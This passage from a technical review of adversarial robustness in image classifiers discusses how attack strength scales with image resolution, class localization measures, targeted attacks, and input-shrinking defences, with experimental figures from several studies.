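The attack also gives only an upper limit on the distance to an error, because PGD may not find the shortest route. This is a particular concern for JPEG compression, whose rounding can hide useful gradients. A JPEG-protected CLIP network was the most robust on ResynthDB at 400 pixels. If the attack underperformed there, the true fall on ResynthDB is larger than reported.

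### The size at which attacks become hard to see

These results give a rough estimate of the image size at which an attack becomes imperceptible, if 2/255 is taken as the lower end of the visibility threshold. The change needed to fool the most robust networks on 90% of images falls below that value between 256 and 400 pixels on VegSeed and Food-30, and between 64 and 128 pixels on ResynthDB. At smaller sizes, attentive viewers might notice the change.

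Networks with standard training have no such crossing point in the range tested. The standard ResNet-50 on Food-30 failed at 0.9/255 even with 64-pixel images, the smallest tested. Extending its trend to smaller images gives a crude estimate of 17 to 23 pixels for the width at the crossing point, where many dishes would be hard to recognise.

### How little of the cube the images fill

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured whether their image classes are localized, which Pal and colleagues had proved necessary for a robust classifier. For each class, they drew the smallest box that was aligned with the principal components and contained every image. If the box has volume V, their measure is

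λ = −ln(V)/n.

The volume is therefore exp(−λn), which shrinks exponentially as n grows if λ is constant and positive. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ). For VegSeed, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so this mean fell from 0.45 to 0.05.

| Average λ | 32 pixels | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, one class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
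| Food-30, one class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, one class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

Most of the localization comes from properties that all the images share, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The classes are still more localized than the whole datasets, and the gap widens as input size increases.

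These measurements explain why the cube bound of 2018 guarantees nothing for such images. If all the images of a class lie inside a box of volume exp(−λn), the density bound U must be at least exp(λn). Substituting this into the bound, with ε² equal to n times the MSE, gives a guaranteed vulnerable share of at most

1 − exp(n(λ − π·MSE))/(2πε).

For large n, this is positive only if π times the MSE is at least about λ. For VegSeed at 64 pixels, λ averages 1.82, while π times the measured MSE is 0.002. The bound would guarantee adversarial examples only for per-pixel changes of about 194/255 or more. Adversarial examples exist at far smaller changes, which this theorem does not explain.

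The values of λ themselves are less reliable. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and a 96-pixel image already has 27,648 dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made about 100 altered versions of each one by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They did not calculate λ at 128, 256 or 400 pixels.

With about 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For independent images with a bell-shaped distribution, this error would account for roughly 0.4 of the 2.1 rise in λ on VegSeed. Altered copies of the same photographs are far from independent, so the error could be larger, but it would have to be very large for the cube bound to hold.

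The boxes also do not establish that a robust classifier exists, because the researchers did not measure the separation between classes.

### Forcing a chosen label

A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "pizza", rather than any wrong label. For the most robust networks, the average targeted attack needed a perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as long as an untargeted one. For the hardest target class, the perturbation had to be 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. On VegSeed and Food-30, the average ratio was lower at 400 pixels than at 64, but on ResynthDB it fell and then rose.

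Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that the relative extra distance shrinks to zero as n grows if images are spread evenly enough through the cube. Suppose every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube. Expanding the target label's region by √(ln(1/V₀)/π) then makes it large enough for concentration of measure to apply. With 15 equal regions, this extra distance is about 0.93 at any image size, which is 2.1/255 per pixel at 64 pixels and 0.3/255 at 400.

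The proof requires a bounded U, which the paper's measurements make implausible for real images. It also requires each label to cover a minimum volume, which the paper considers reasonable for an accurate classifier. But accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of that volume, because photographs fill almost none of the cube and the network could give one label to nearly all the images that look like static. The experiments provide better evidence than the theorem does that targeted attacks remain practical.

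### Larger inputs at ImageNet scale

Haldar and colleagues had already found the same increase in vulnerability with image size, using photographs of dogs and churches from ImageNet. They trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of three image widths (64, 128 and 320 pixels). Estimates of intrinsic dimension from local PCA and two neighbour-counting methods did not change with size. This favours codimension over intrinsic dimension as the explanation, although those estimators may miss fine detail.

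Pan and Zufelt trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224 pixels, but the attacks were too strong to reveal a trend. Accuracy under attack was between 0 and 3.1% at every size, even though the smallest budget was 2/255.

Adversarially trained networks, by contrast, can be more robust on images somewhat larger than those they were trained on. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks on 224-pixel photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then tested them at other sizes without retraining. All eight networks in their main comparison were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains in robust accuracy of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for their largest convolutional network under AutoAttack. The last column is calculated from the others.

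| Test width | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | Correctly classified images that withstood 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% | 72% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% | 74% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% | 75% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% | 74% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% | 73% |

Much of the gain comes from better recognition of clean photographs. Among the images the network recognised, the share that withstood an attack at 4/255 hardly changed. At 8/255, that share fell from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320, so the extra pixels helped the attacker.

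The near-constant result at 4/255 is still hard to reconcile with the 2026 trend. Going from 224 to 320 pixels doubles n. If the tolerated per-pixel change had fallen as fast as it did for ResNet-50 on Food-30, robust accuracy at 4/255 should have dropped by four or five percentage points, but it rose by half a point.

Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Singh and colleagues changed only the test size, and their network had probably trained against a much stronger attack per pixel than the 400-pixel networks of 2026. Training on random crops tends to make objects look larger than they do in test images, and a higher test resolution may correct for that. When the researchers tested ℓ2 attacks with the same per-pixel budget at every size, higher resolution brought only marginal gains.

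A later comparison suggests the opposite. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them, using CLIP encoders that take 224- or 336-pixel images. Under a PGD attack at 4/255, the captioning score on one set of photographs fell from 116 to 90 with the 224-pixel encoder and from 119 to 19 with the 336-pixel encoder. At 16/255, which encoder did better depended on the task.

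The two encoders are different networks, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of input size. The attack on the smaller encoder may also have been weak, since this system kept over three quarters of its score at 4/255, where undefended image classifiers usually fail almost completely.

### Shrinking images as a defence

If larger images are easier to attack, a defender might shrink them before classification. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) reported that transforming images could be surprisingly effective against existing attacks, especially if the network had trained on transformed images. Shrinking blurs a perturbation designed for the full-size image, but the defence looks much weaker when the attacker designs the perturbation with the shrinking in mind.

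*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) tested this on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by shrinking each 227×227-pixel image and enlarging it again before AlexNet classified it. The attacker computed DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet without this resizing, then made them 2 to 10 times as strong.

| Width after shrinking | Accuracy without attack | Labels changed, original strength | 5 times | 10 times |
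|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 33% | 94% | 98% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 36% | 89% | 96% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 42% | 75% | 88% |

The original perturbations averaged 0.16/255 per pixel, so even ten times that is below the likely threshold of visibility. A direct attack on the network that included the shrinking step was as effective as the attack on the original network. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) likewise found that shrinking 224-pixel images to 96 or 128 pixels weakened attacks computed at full size but not attacks computed after shrinking.

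In Pan and Zufelt's compression tests on ImageNet, smaller images did not always do better, even against simpler attacks. When they smoothed attacked images with total variation minimisation, 224-pixel images gave the highest accuracy at every budget. With JPEG compression, 224-pixel images did well at small budgets but very poorly at 8/255 and 16/255.

A more elaborate defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), gives a network copies of the image shrunk to different sizes, with random noise added, and combines predictions from several layers. The paper reported high robustness without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network using the released code and tested it on 100 images at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

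Those figures were misleading because the randomness and the rule for combining predictions hid useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues replaced that rule with a simple average, attacked the altered network and applied the resulting perturbations to the original network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over many random runs reduced it to 28%, and adding more steps and a different loss reduced it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, their best attacks reduced accuracy to 14%.

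*Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that training on random subsets of pixels improves robustness but slightly reduces accuracy. Random preprocessing can hide gradients, so this result needs a similarly careful test.

Careless shrinking can create a new weakness. Some resizing methods ignore many of the original pixels, so an attacker can hide a second picture in the pixels they keep. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels during shrinking, eliminated this attack but reduced performance by about two percent.

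Shrinking can still help if it averages pixels properly and the network has trained on the smaller images. Averaging a block of pixels cannot increase the per-pixel change, as in the proof for enlarged digits. A defender could therefore average each 4×4 block of a 256-pixel Food-30 photograph and use the most robust 64-pixel network. Even an attacker who knew about the averaging would need about 4.5/255 per pixel to fool 90% of the images that this network recognises, compared with 2.4/255 for the 256-pixel network. (This ignores the small difference between averaging and bilinear interpolation.)

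Lower resolution reduces accuracy on clean photographs. With standard training, it also adds too little robustness to make the attack visible, because the 64-pixel ResNet-50 still fails at a perturbation of 0.9/255.
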